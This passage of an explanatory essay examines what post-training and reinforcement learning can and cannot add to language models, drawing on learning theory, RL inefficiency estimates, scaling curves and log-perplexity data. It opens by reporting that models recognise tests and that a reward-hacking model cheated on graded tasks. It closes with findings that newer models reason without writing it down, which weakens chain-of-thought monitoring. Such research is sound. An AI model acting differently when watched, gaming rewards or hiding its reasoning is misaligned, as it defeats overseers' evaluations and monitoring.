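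It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is becoming harder to accept. Transformer reports that references to being tested appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in its predecessor's, and that Apollo concluded this weakened its own results. Anthropic is similarly concerned that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers realise, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

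A model that behaves well in one setting may misbehave in another. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating, a form of reward hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests unrelated to grading. When the same kinds of request looked like part of a graded task, it did things it otherwise refused to do. A developer who ran only the ordinary safety tests would have reported a low failure rate that was accurate only for those tests.

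Anthropic has written that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). After post-training, a developer can promise only a failure rate with a margin of error, for a named model and a described set of situations. The developer would need to measure that rate again if the model had new tools, much longer conversations or another round of training.

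## Why is there no general impossibility theorem?

No theorem limits what the next round of training can change, so a developer has to measure a model again after each round. For such a theorem, M in the general form of a bound would include every way of training a base model. Some of the obstacles to proving one are mathematical, and others arise because post-training and new abilities are hard to define precisely enough to prove anything about them.

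### What a transformer can represent

Post-training can change every weight in a model, so a developer with enough data and computing power could overwrite the base model and in effect train a new one. If C is unlimited, the starting model therefore sets no limit. The remaining limit is the architecture, which determines what the network can compute with the best possible weights.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and theorists know a good deal about what transformers can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. A transformer that answers immediately passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can do a lot in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. If its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, the class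 of problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with fixed depth and polynomial size (growing no faster than a fixed power of the input length). Following a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps is probably outside this class, because every swap acts on the result of the one before. Nobody has proved this, or even ruled out that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

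A model that writes out its reasoning can build each step on the last. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute. The last row of the table comes from other work that Kolaitis and Sengupta cover.

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
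| None | Only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Any finite-state process, such as the five cups |
| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems with polynomial-time solutions |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer program can compute |

The proofs make the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols. Each token records one step of the machine. To find the current symbol, the network adds up all past movements to work out the machine's position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads what it wrote. A program that runs for a million steps therefore takes about a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the usual normalisation. A 2026 proof in Kolaitis and Sengupta's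 survey covers softmax attention, the kind used in practice, when the reasoning is unlimited.

These results do contain a bound on all post-training. If the five-cup problem is outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, no training method can make a fixed transformer solve it at every length without written reasoning. But a large enough model could still handle any particular length, and the bound no longer applies if the model can write out its reasoning. Storage is another limit. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters holds 2 gigabytes, so no training method can make it reproduce 3 gigabytes of random data unless it can look the data up in a file.

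*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) cites a proof that a two-layer transformer can evaluate any polynomial-size circuit if it writes enough steps. The architecture therefore rules out very little that people want from a model. Knowing that good weights exist doesn't tell a developer how to find them, but some theorems about training are encouraging. One is the same paper's result that transformers can learn chain-of-thought reasoning with length generalization.

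### Methods that nobody has invented yet

A theorem can cover only methods that someone has defined, and developers keep adding new ones. The exponential bound on reward queries no longer applies when a developer scores each step. Limits that depend on the base model's coverage do not apply when a stronger model supplies solutions, and a curriculum can raise that coverage. The hallucination theorem applies only to models that stay calibrated.

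Foster and colleagues also prove that polynomial-time training cannot match the guarantees of search at inference time if it must produce an ordinary model of the same kind as the original. A developer can get around this limit by using more computation for each answer.

An older example from learning theory shows how much such a restriction matters. Suppose a learner has to find a hidden rule of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" from examples. Finding a rule written in that form is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. But the same rule can also be written as "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)", and a learner that may use this second form can find a rule efficiently. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, conclude from such cases that a hardness proof settles whether people can learn something in practice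 only if the proof covers learners that may express their results in any form.

What the learner may do during training matters as much. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, an essay on open problems in reinforcement learning, describes a setting in which good exploration is possible and the learner's set of candidate functions includes the right one. Nobody knows whether efficient learning is always possible in this setting, and some theorists conjecture that it isn't. But an efficient algorithm exists if the learner can return to any situation it has already met. A language model can restart from any earlier point in its own text, so a proof of the conjecture might not apply to it.

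Data on released models show that a limit can hold for some abilities and fail for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates, for a given amount of pre-training computation, the best performance that developers reach after post-training. This limit was stable over time on most tasks, but in mathematical reasoning it kept rising as methods improved.

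A theorem could avoid being overtaken in this way only if it covered every procedure that turns data and feedback into a model. It would then be a theorem about learning in general, and it would limit pre-training too.

### Why such a proof would settle P versus NP

Computer scientists call a method efficient if it takes polynomial time. P is the class of problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions an efficient method can check. Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP because a completed grid is quick to check, even if filling it in is slow. Whether P equals NP has been an open question for 55 years.

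Learning from examples is closely related to this question. Suppose a small circuit computes the right answers to some task. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed circuit fits a set of worked examples, so finding a small circuit that fits them is an NP problem. If P = NP, a computer could find one efficiently.

A circuit that fits the examples will also work on new cases if there are enough examples. At most $2^s$ circuits have a description of $s$ bits. One that is wrong in more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases fits $m$ random examples with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The chance that any such bad circuit fits them all is then below $\delta$ if

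$$m \;\ge\; \frac{s\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

About 69 million examples are enough for a circuit whose description is a million bits (125 kilobytes) long, when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 1%.

If P = NP, an efficient algorithm can learn any task that has a small circuit and that a modest amount of data is enough to determine. A proof that no efficient algorithm can learn one of these tasks would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant made this observation in 1988. Blanc, Koch and colleagues write in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) that it applies to almost all the classes of task that learning theorists commonly study. Learning could still be impractical if P = NP, because an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps also counts as efficient. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha makes the same point about codebreaking in Ya Libnan's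 *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026).

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern arithmetic with polynomials and do not settle it, but they might supply useful methods. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

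Even that proof might not give a theorem about learning, because it would show that some NP problems are hard in the worst case, and a learner could still do well on the examples it sees. In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao asked whether P ≠ NP implies that small circuits are hard to learn. They found that many standard ways of proving this would either have consequences that complexity theorists consider implausible or be a breakthrough in cryptography.

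Theorists can prove without any assumption that learning is hard if they choose a large enough class of tasks. In *On the Structure of Learnability beyond P/poly*, Rajgopal and Santhanam show that no efficient learner can do even slightly better than guessing on every task in a class called BPE/poly, even if it can ask for the answer to any input. But that class includes tasks that may take exponential time. They say that proving hardness for tasks with small circuits is at least as difficult as settling P versus NP.

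### Counting questions instead of computation

The exponential bound on reward queries needs no assumption about P and NP, because it limits the number of queries however much computation the learner does. If a learner has to guess a 20-digit number and is told only whether each guess is right, even an infinitely fast computer won't reduce the number of guesses it needs, because each wrong guess rules out only one number.

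The bound assumes that the learner cannot read the checker's program. If it can, finding a number that the program accepts becomes an NP problem, which a computer could solve efficiently without guessing if P = NP. Many real checkers have public rules. For example, Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts whatever follows from its published rules. A model that has learned those rules can work out what will pass, and a bound on black-box queries does not limit this reasoning.

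Theorists can prove unconditional results about learning from examples in the same way, by restricting what the learner sees. Applebaum and colleagues mention the statistical query model, in which a learner gets only approximate averages over the examples. Parity problems, which are also a hard case for outcome rewards, are very hard in this model because the averages reveal almost nothing. But a learner that sees the examples themselves can treat each one as an equation and solve the equations quickly. With 20 unknown bits, it needs only slightly more than 20 examples.

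### What cryptography adds

If we assume that certain codes are secure, which no one has proved, we can prove a limit on every efficient learner, whatever it does with its examples. Kearns and Valiant explain why using a code in which the recipient publishes a program for encrypting messages but keeps the decryption key secret. An eavesdropper can use the program to encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each encrypted message, paired with its original, is a worked example of decryption. If she could efficiently learn to decrypt from these examples, she could read messages that other people send to the recipient. So if the code is secure, no efficient learner can learn to decrypt it, even though a small circuit containing the key can do so perfectly.

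Kearns and Valiant then looked for the simplest tasks to which this argument applies. They proved that an efficient learner for logical formulas, finite-state machines or threshold circuits of constant depth could be used to break RSA, a widely used encryption system. The proof holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing and may express what it has learned in any form. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size define $\mathrm{TC}^0$, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that sufficiently wide transformers can compute everything in that class without written reasoning. If RSA is secure, there are therefore tasks that a transformer with the right weights could do in a single pass but that no efficient method could teach it from examples.

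This comes close to a general impossibility theorem, and it covers post-training along with everything else. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* extends this kind of result to generative models by proving that if a standard form of learning to classify is hard, then learning to produce new samples in the style of given ones is hard too.

The theorem still depends on F. A developer can solve the problem by giving the learner Alice's key, just as a worked solution can help a reinforcement learning run that otherwise never succeeds. The assumption could also be false. Ya Libnan reports that Aaronson was "virtually certain" in November 2026 that AI companies had major unpublished cryptographic results.

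### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

No-free-lunch theorems seem to offer a limit without any such assumption. They show that, averaged over every possible task, no learner is better than any other on cases it has not seen. For example, suppose each possible task is one way of answering 1,024 yes-or-no questions, and a learner has seen 1,000 of the answers. Among the tasks that match those answers, every combination of the other 24 is equally common, so any method gets 12 of them right on average.

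The calculation is correct, but it averages over tasks that are almost all random noise. Fewer than one in $10^{157}$ of these tasks has a description shorter than 500 bits. Arithmetic, grammar and programming have short rules compared with the number of cases they cover, so they belong to a tiny minority that has almost no effect on the average. The theorem applies equally to pre-training and to human learning, and both evidently achieve a great deal.

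Worst-case theorems have a similar weakness. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* describes the standard hard case for reinforcement learning. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and only one complete sequence of choices earns a reward. The task is hard because the agent sees no sign along the way of whether it is getting closer. Someone solving an equation or debugging a program usually sees such signs.

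These theorems do show that a guarantee of success must assume something about the task, but nobody has a mathematical description of the structure that real tasks share. Theorists have added assumptions that make efficient learning provable, though these can be a poor guide to practice. For example, many positive results in reinforcement learning require a condition called completeness, which can fail when a single function is added to the set that the learner chooses from. Developers use ever larger networks without expecting training to break down for that reason, so the essay's author considers the theory to be at odds with practice.

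### What would count as a new ability?

A proof that post-training cannot create new abilities would also need a definition of a new ability, and researchers have not agreed on one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, proposed a definition in May 2026. They call the behaviours that a model can practically produce, with limited sampling, search and training, its accessible support. Post-training is elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creation if it enlarges the set. By this test, instruction tuning can create an ability if the examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning may only elicit one. Li and Liu describe four cases:

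| Where the behaviour is | Before training | What it takes to make it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| In a basin | The model produces it regularly | Examples or preferences |
| In the tail | It turns up only among many samples | A reward that picks out the rare successes |
| Behind a barrier | It depends on a series of unlikely steps | Search, rewards for steps, or tools |
| Outside the support | It has a probability of zero | New information or a different model |

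With a light enough KL penalty, training can raise a success rate from one in a million to near-certainty just by reweighting answers the model could already give. A sudden improvement therefore does not prove that training has created a new skill.

Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic idea, with no single way of measuring it. Like effective support, it depends on the budget. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a laboratory that makes 1,000 attempts will probably see no solution, while one that makes a million almost certainly will see one. The same training run would therefore count as creation for the first laboratory and elicitation for the second.

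The line between a tail and a barrier is also less clear than the table suggests, because an answer that requires a series of unlikely steps is just a very unlikely answer. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy, because feedback on each step can replace a hopeless search for the whole answer.

Besides measuring full solutions, Qu proposes testing whether the model can carry out each part of a solution separately. If a model has mastered the parts but produces no complete solutions before training, and produces them within a large number of samples afterward, Qu counts this as evidence that it has learned to combine the parts. If the model hadn't mastered the parts either, it needs other training first. The method requires a correct list of parts, which is hard to get outside artificial tasks. A model that solves a problem but fails the tests of its supposed parts may be solving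 it another way.

These definitions can disagree with the one based on program length. Under that definition, a month of reinforcement learning might add very little, because the code that runs it is short. The disagreement affects only theorems about "new" abilities. A theorem about reaching a set target, such as 90% accuracy on a defined set of problems, could avoid the disagreement but would still face the other obstacles.

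### Arguments from undecidability

Another kind of argument starts from Rice's theorem and is meant to show that nobody can guarantee good behaviour. According to the theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Transformers with unlimited written reasoning can imitate any program, so no checker can decide for every such model whether it will ever write a certain forbidden sentence.

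The proof shows that a perfect checker for the forbidden sentence could be used to determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs. To use the checker this way, one would build a model that runs the program step by step in its reasoning and writes the forbidden sentence if the program stops, then check whether the model ever writes it.

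This rules out a universal checker, but it does not prevent a developer from training one model that has the right property and having good reason to believe that it does. For example, a program that always replies "I don't know" never writes the forbidden sentence, and the proof takes one line. More useful programs are harder to verify, but engineers do prove that particular programs meet their specifications, even though Rice's theorem applies to software in general.

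A checker can also approve a model only when it finds a proof that the model is safe, and reject all others. It will reject some safe models, but it will never approve an unsafe one. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the checker does not have to classify every model correctly.

Real systems also limit the length of prompts and answers, which makes the question decidable in principle, since a checker could try every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens, too many to try in practice. The obstacle is the amount of computation checking takes, which Rice's theorem does not estimate. Gan and colleagues list the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the field's open problems.

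### Theorems that look attainable

A bound can cover every training algorithm if it limits the feedback instead of the method. There are at most $2^T$ different sequences of $T$ yes-or-no verdicts, so a training procedure with its random choices fixed can produce at most $2^T$ different models. Teaching a model a million arbitrary bits through such verdicts alone therefore takes at least a million of them. The bound is much weaker for skills that take little information to bring out. A 4,358-bit program was enough to raise Olmo 3 to 72% on school mathematics, so the bound cannot rule out the same gain from about 4,400 verdicts.

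Theorists can also prove trade-offs between data and computation. Blanc and colleagues construct tasks that each hide the solution to a logic puzzle. Every useful example shows the puzzle and one digit of an encoded copy of the solution. For a puzzle with $n$ variables, a learner with a number of examples proportional to $n$ can read off the solution quickly. A learner with only about $\log n$ examples has to solve the puzzle itself, which takes more than polynomial time if P ≠ NP. Something similar seems to happen in post-training when worked solutions spare a model a search that would take too much computation. A theorem of this form for language models would give the number of worked solutions a developer needs to avoid a given amount of search.

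Blanc and colleagues also proved a sharper version, in which a learner with too few examples needs exponential time. It relies on the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a central logic problem, and Eurasia Review explains that these refute the hypothesis. The sharper version can therefore no longer rely on that assumption, but the version that assumes only P ≠ NP is unaffected.

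For reinforcement learning, the most useful theorem would probably bound transfer, meaning how far success on one set of problems can raise a model's success rate on another. If the success rate on a problem is tiny and stays fixed, a training run will probably never sample a correct answer to it, but training on other problems can raise that rate. A bound on transfer would therefore limit what a whole training run can achieve. It would need a measure of how closely the problems are related, and it would hold only for models and tasks on which someone had checked that measure.

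## How much progress has post-training brought, and at what cost?

Since late 2024, reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, has made language models far better at mathematics and programming. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that it is nonetheless an inefficient way to train them. He estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of reinforcement learning than from an hour of pre-training.

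### One verdict per episode

The argument is based on counting bits of information, where one bit is enough to tell a model which of two equally likely things happened. In pre-training, each token shows the model which of up to 100,000 possible tokens came next, which provides at most about 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is gets only about 11 bits from the next one, and a well-trained model gets about 3 because it can already predict so much from the context.

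In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, so the text contains no news. With an outcome reward, the news comes when the checker judges the finished answer, and a right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit. If a token takes about as much computation in both kinds of training, the gap depends on the length of the answer:

| Tokens per answer | Most that reinforcement learning can give, in bits per token | Pre-training, at 3 bits per token, gives |
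|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 times as much |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times as much |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million times as much |

The original DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Agents that work on long software tasks use far more. Developers rarely publish these figures, but Ord considers a million output tokens a reasonable guess for tasks that take a person an hour or two.

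Even one bit is the best case, as a footnote in the essay points out. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in a verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is largest when $p$ is one half. A verdict that everyone expected tells the model little. GRPO wastes effort in a similar way, because a group of answers that are all right teaches the model no more than a group that are all wrong:

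| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Groups of 16 that contain both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | more than 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 1.6% |

Making a good model reliable is slow, as is teaching a weak one, because most groups of answers get identical rewards and so give no training signal. At a success rate of 99%, this happens in 85% of groups. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that training reached a higher final score when they ignored these groups. Permanently dropping a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time also helped.

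### Few bits, but useful ones

Ord acknowledges that a limit on the information a model receives doesn't show how much it learns. A model may fail to absorb most of what pre-training offers. Much of that information is also worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas knowing whether an attempt at a task worked is nearly always useful.

The bit counts also look less alarming because some improvements need so little information. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, 4,358 bits were enough for Olmo 3's large gain in school mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems at every training step, so a single step could deliver up to 8,192 bits. The whole 200-step run could deliver at most 1.6 million bits, or about 205 kilobytes, yet it improved the models' mathematics.

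Developers can also get more than one bit from an episode. A score from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits, which hardly matters if the answer is a million tokens long. Feedback on 100 separate steps could carry 100 bits or more, which would cut a millionfold gap to ten-thousandfold. But a model that grades intermediate reasoning also uses computing power, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes it when comparing ways to use a fixed compute budget.

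Ord argues that reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches a narrow range of skills in depth, while pre-training teaches a little about everything. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but learning one game usually got in the way of learning another. If language models are similar, they should improve mostly on the kinds of task that developers choose to train them on, with fewer unexpected gains on other tasks.

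Cheng and colleagues' results fit this only in part. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, which was not in the training data, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Training on one subject can therefore help with another, but improvement on the first is a poor predictor of improvement on the second.

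They also prove a theorem about this kind of transfer, for a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose training on one problem makes strategy A 100 times more likely relative to strategy B. On a new problem whose features overlap with the first by a fraction $c$, the relative increase is a factor of $100^c$. With an overlap of one half, that factor is 10, so a model that used A on 10% of its attempts at the new problem now uses it on 53%. This helps if A works on the new problem and hurts if only B does. The theorem assumes frozen features and a fixed list of strategies, so it covers how training redistributes existing habits but not whether training creates new ones.

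The trained Qwen model used fewer distinct strategies than the base model, averaging 2.66 per question across 240 questions, compared with 3.24. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that those strategies were new, because a strategy the base model uses 4% of the time has a 52% chance of being absent from 16 answers.

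### Reading OpenAI's charts

Ord has also estimated how much extra reinforcement learning improves performance, using the charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. On the AIME, giving o1 100 times as much computing power for its answers raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Over a longer range, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% with early o1 training to 88% with o3. On average, each tenfold increase added about 30 points when the computing power was used for answers and about 16 when it was used for reinforcement learning.

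Ord derives a rule of thumb from this: matching the benefit of thinking three times as long takes ten times as much reinforcement learning. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training computation as the one before. Other estimates suggest that such a jump helps about as much as thinking 1,000 times as long. By the rule of thumb, matching that benefit would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

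The last figure is uncertain because it multiplies several rough ratios. OpenAI also removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the scale. The charts show percentage scores on only one competition, where a gain of 16 points depends on how many problems happen to be slightly too hard for the model. The slope of the two lines is better supported than anything Ord infers from it.

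Ord had earlier compared a base model with a reasoning model and found that most of the improvement came from longer answers. Training raised the score somewhat at a fixed length, but the model gained much more by writing chains of thought about 30 times as long. This distinction matters for cost, because a developer trains a model once but pays for long answers every time someone uses it. It is less clear what caused the improvement, because the base model could not make good use of that much extra length until reinforcement learning taught it to.

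At first, developers could get gains from more reinforcement learning with little extra computation because they were doing so little of it. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for pre-training. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the computation used for pre-training. Once it uses as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point, and concluded that progress from adding computing power would slow. SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training takes 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing by the end of 2026 would put them past it.

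### Curves that bend

The straight lines on OpenAI's charts must bend eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. To find out where, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning runs, most of them with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. They fitted the results to an S-shaped curve,

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

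where $C$ is the amount of computation, $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and $B = 2$ would score 28% at half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and 52% at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$. Each doubling adds 12 points, which looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But a further fivefold increase adds less than 8 points, and after that less than half a point remains to be gained. Someone who had seen only the straight part could not have said where the gains would stop.

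With a stable recipe, the early part of a run predicted the rest well. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and performance over the next 50,000 followed it closely. They tested on problems held out from the training collection, so the forecast was for performance on problems of the same kind.

The ceilings depended on training details unrelated to what the base model knows. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Different loss functions, larger batches and longer answers also changed the ceiling, while several popular refinements only helped the model reach it sooner. A plateau in a training run is therefore evidence about the recipe, and a developer who hits one should suspect the software before the base model. The base model also matters, since the larger Llama 4 Scout surpassed the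 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that such forecasts have a limited range. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically why S-shaped and straight-line laws can both be good local approximations. When they used early results to predict later ones, however, reliability varied with the training mixture and the subject tested. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, covers small agents playing two video games, not language models. The average game score was hard to extrapolate, but an Elo rating, which ranks agents by how often one outscores another, rose steadily with the logarithm of computation. In one game, ten times as much training added about 241 points, enough on the usual Elo scale to win four comparisons out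 of five.

The law held at budgets ten to a hundred times larger than those used to fit it, but Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such laws in every environment. In the other game, the best model size did not always grow with the budget, which they connect to a known problem where learning one part of a task interferes with learning another. Their success with Elo also shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of measure. For language models, one proposed measure does not use benchmarks at all.

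### Log-perplexity and the base model

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the quality of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured by log-perplexity, their average prediction error per token. Pachocki wants this measure to help set shared limits on development. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

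GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model that scored about 0.76, the company began to get groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems that staff had been trying on models for more than a year. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the actual next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Those small steps compound over a long text. A drop of 0.15 per token makes a typical passage of 100 tokens $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, times as probable. If the same held for the solution to a hard problem, that solution could become probable enough for reinforcement learning to find. This isn't guaranteed, because an average can improve while the model still gives some good answers almost no chance, as the work on coverage showed.

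Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, noticed that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same in the chart, although they are nearly three years apart. Users saw enormous progress in that time. Mowshowitz concludes that, at least at OpenAI, nearly all the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Base models began to improve again, and quickly, with GPT-5.3.

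Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports how he compared log-perplexity with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capabilities index |
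|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the base model hardly changed. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better base model but no reasoning training on that scale, gained 10 points. The index also rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while log-perplexity stayed nearly constant.

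### Who gets the credit?

Pachocki describes post-training as a set of techniques for eliciting abilities that pre-training created. By his account, GPT-4 could already make productive use of a chain of thought, which is why OpenAI trained reasoning models. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, despite the apparent contradiction, because the abilities might have been present in 2023 and taken three years to bring out.

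Dividing the credit between pre-training and post-training may not make sense. Suppose an old base model solves a kind of problem one time in a million and a new one solves it one time in a hundred. Reinforcement learning takes the new model to 90% but does nothing for the old one, which almost never produces a success to reinforce. Post-training added 89 of the new model's 90 percentage points, but only because the base model was better to begin with. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports similar evidence from chess. It trained models on records of human behaviour and then with reinforcement learning, and found that extra pre-training kept improving pass@k at large $k$.

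Log-perplexity cannot distinguish a model that learned a completely new skill during reinforcement learning from one that only became more reliable, because OpenAI measures it on the base model, before reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledges this limitation and notes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without changing their perplexity.

The series can show that certain gains did not need better prediction of this text. The clearest example is the 22-point gain on the index from GPT-4o to o3. That gain may still include the effect of mid-training, since a few billion tokens of worked mathematics could prepare a model for reinforcement learning without making it noticeably better at predicting OpenAI's code. It also includes the effect of letting o3 think for longer, which the index does not separate from the effect of training.

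The flat stretch may be partly an illusion. Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, and OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of text. A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also hide progress. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for the change. Suppose the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, so that 1,000 old tokens became 950 new ones. Total error would fall by almost 6%, from 910 for GPT-4 to 859 for GPT-4o, but error per token would fall by less than 1%, from 0.91 to 0.904.

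Dividing the error by the number of bytes would avoid the problem, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has suggested that companies do this when they compare models. For now, Microsoft can compare its models directly with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and has access to the test set. Its MAI-2 base model scores 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

It is also unknown how low the number can go, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible value is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects gains to look smaller but matter more as models approach that limit.

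The link between 0.76 and new mathematics is the weakest part of the argument for pre-training, because it rests on one company's experience with one model upgrade. Mowshowitz objects that everything about these models has been improving at once, so a correlation in time is weak evidence of the cause. Pachocki grants that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. OpenAI could test the claim by applying the newest post-training to an older base model and trying it on the same open problems.

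Renewed progress in base models has made one of Ord's premises out of date. In October 2025, Ord saw little sign of progress from scaling up pre-training, so further gains had to come mainly from reinforcement learning and longer answers. Pachocki attributes the steep fall of 2026 mainly to long-running investments in research and computing. The breakthroughs of that year don't refute Ord's estimate of what reinforcement learning costs, because reinforcement learning no longer had to produce them alone.

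### Reasoning that stays off the page

Better base models also change what post-training has to teach. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pre-training. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that the newer ones increasingly solve hard problems without writing out detailed reasoning.

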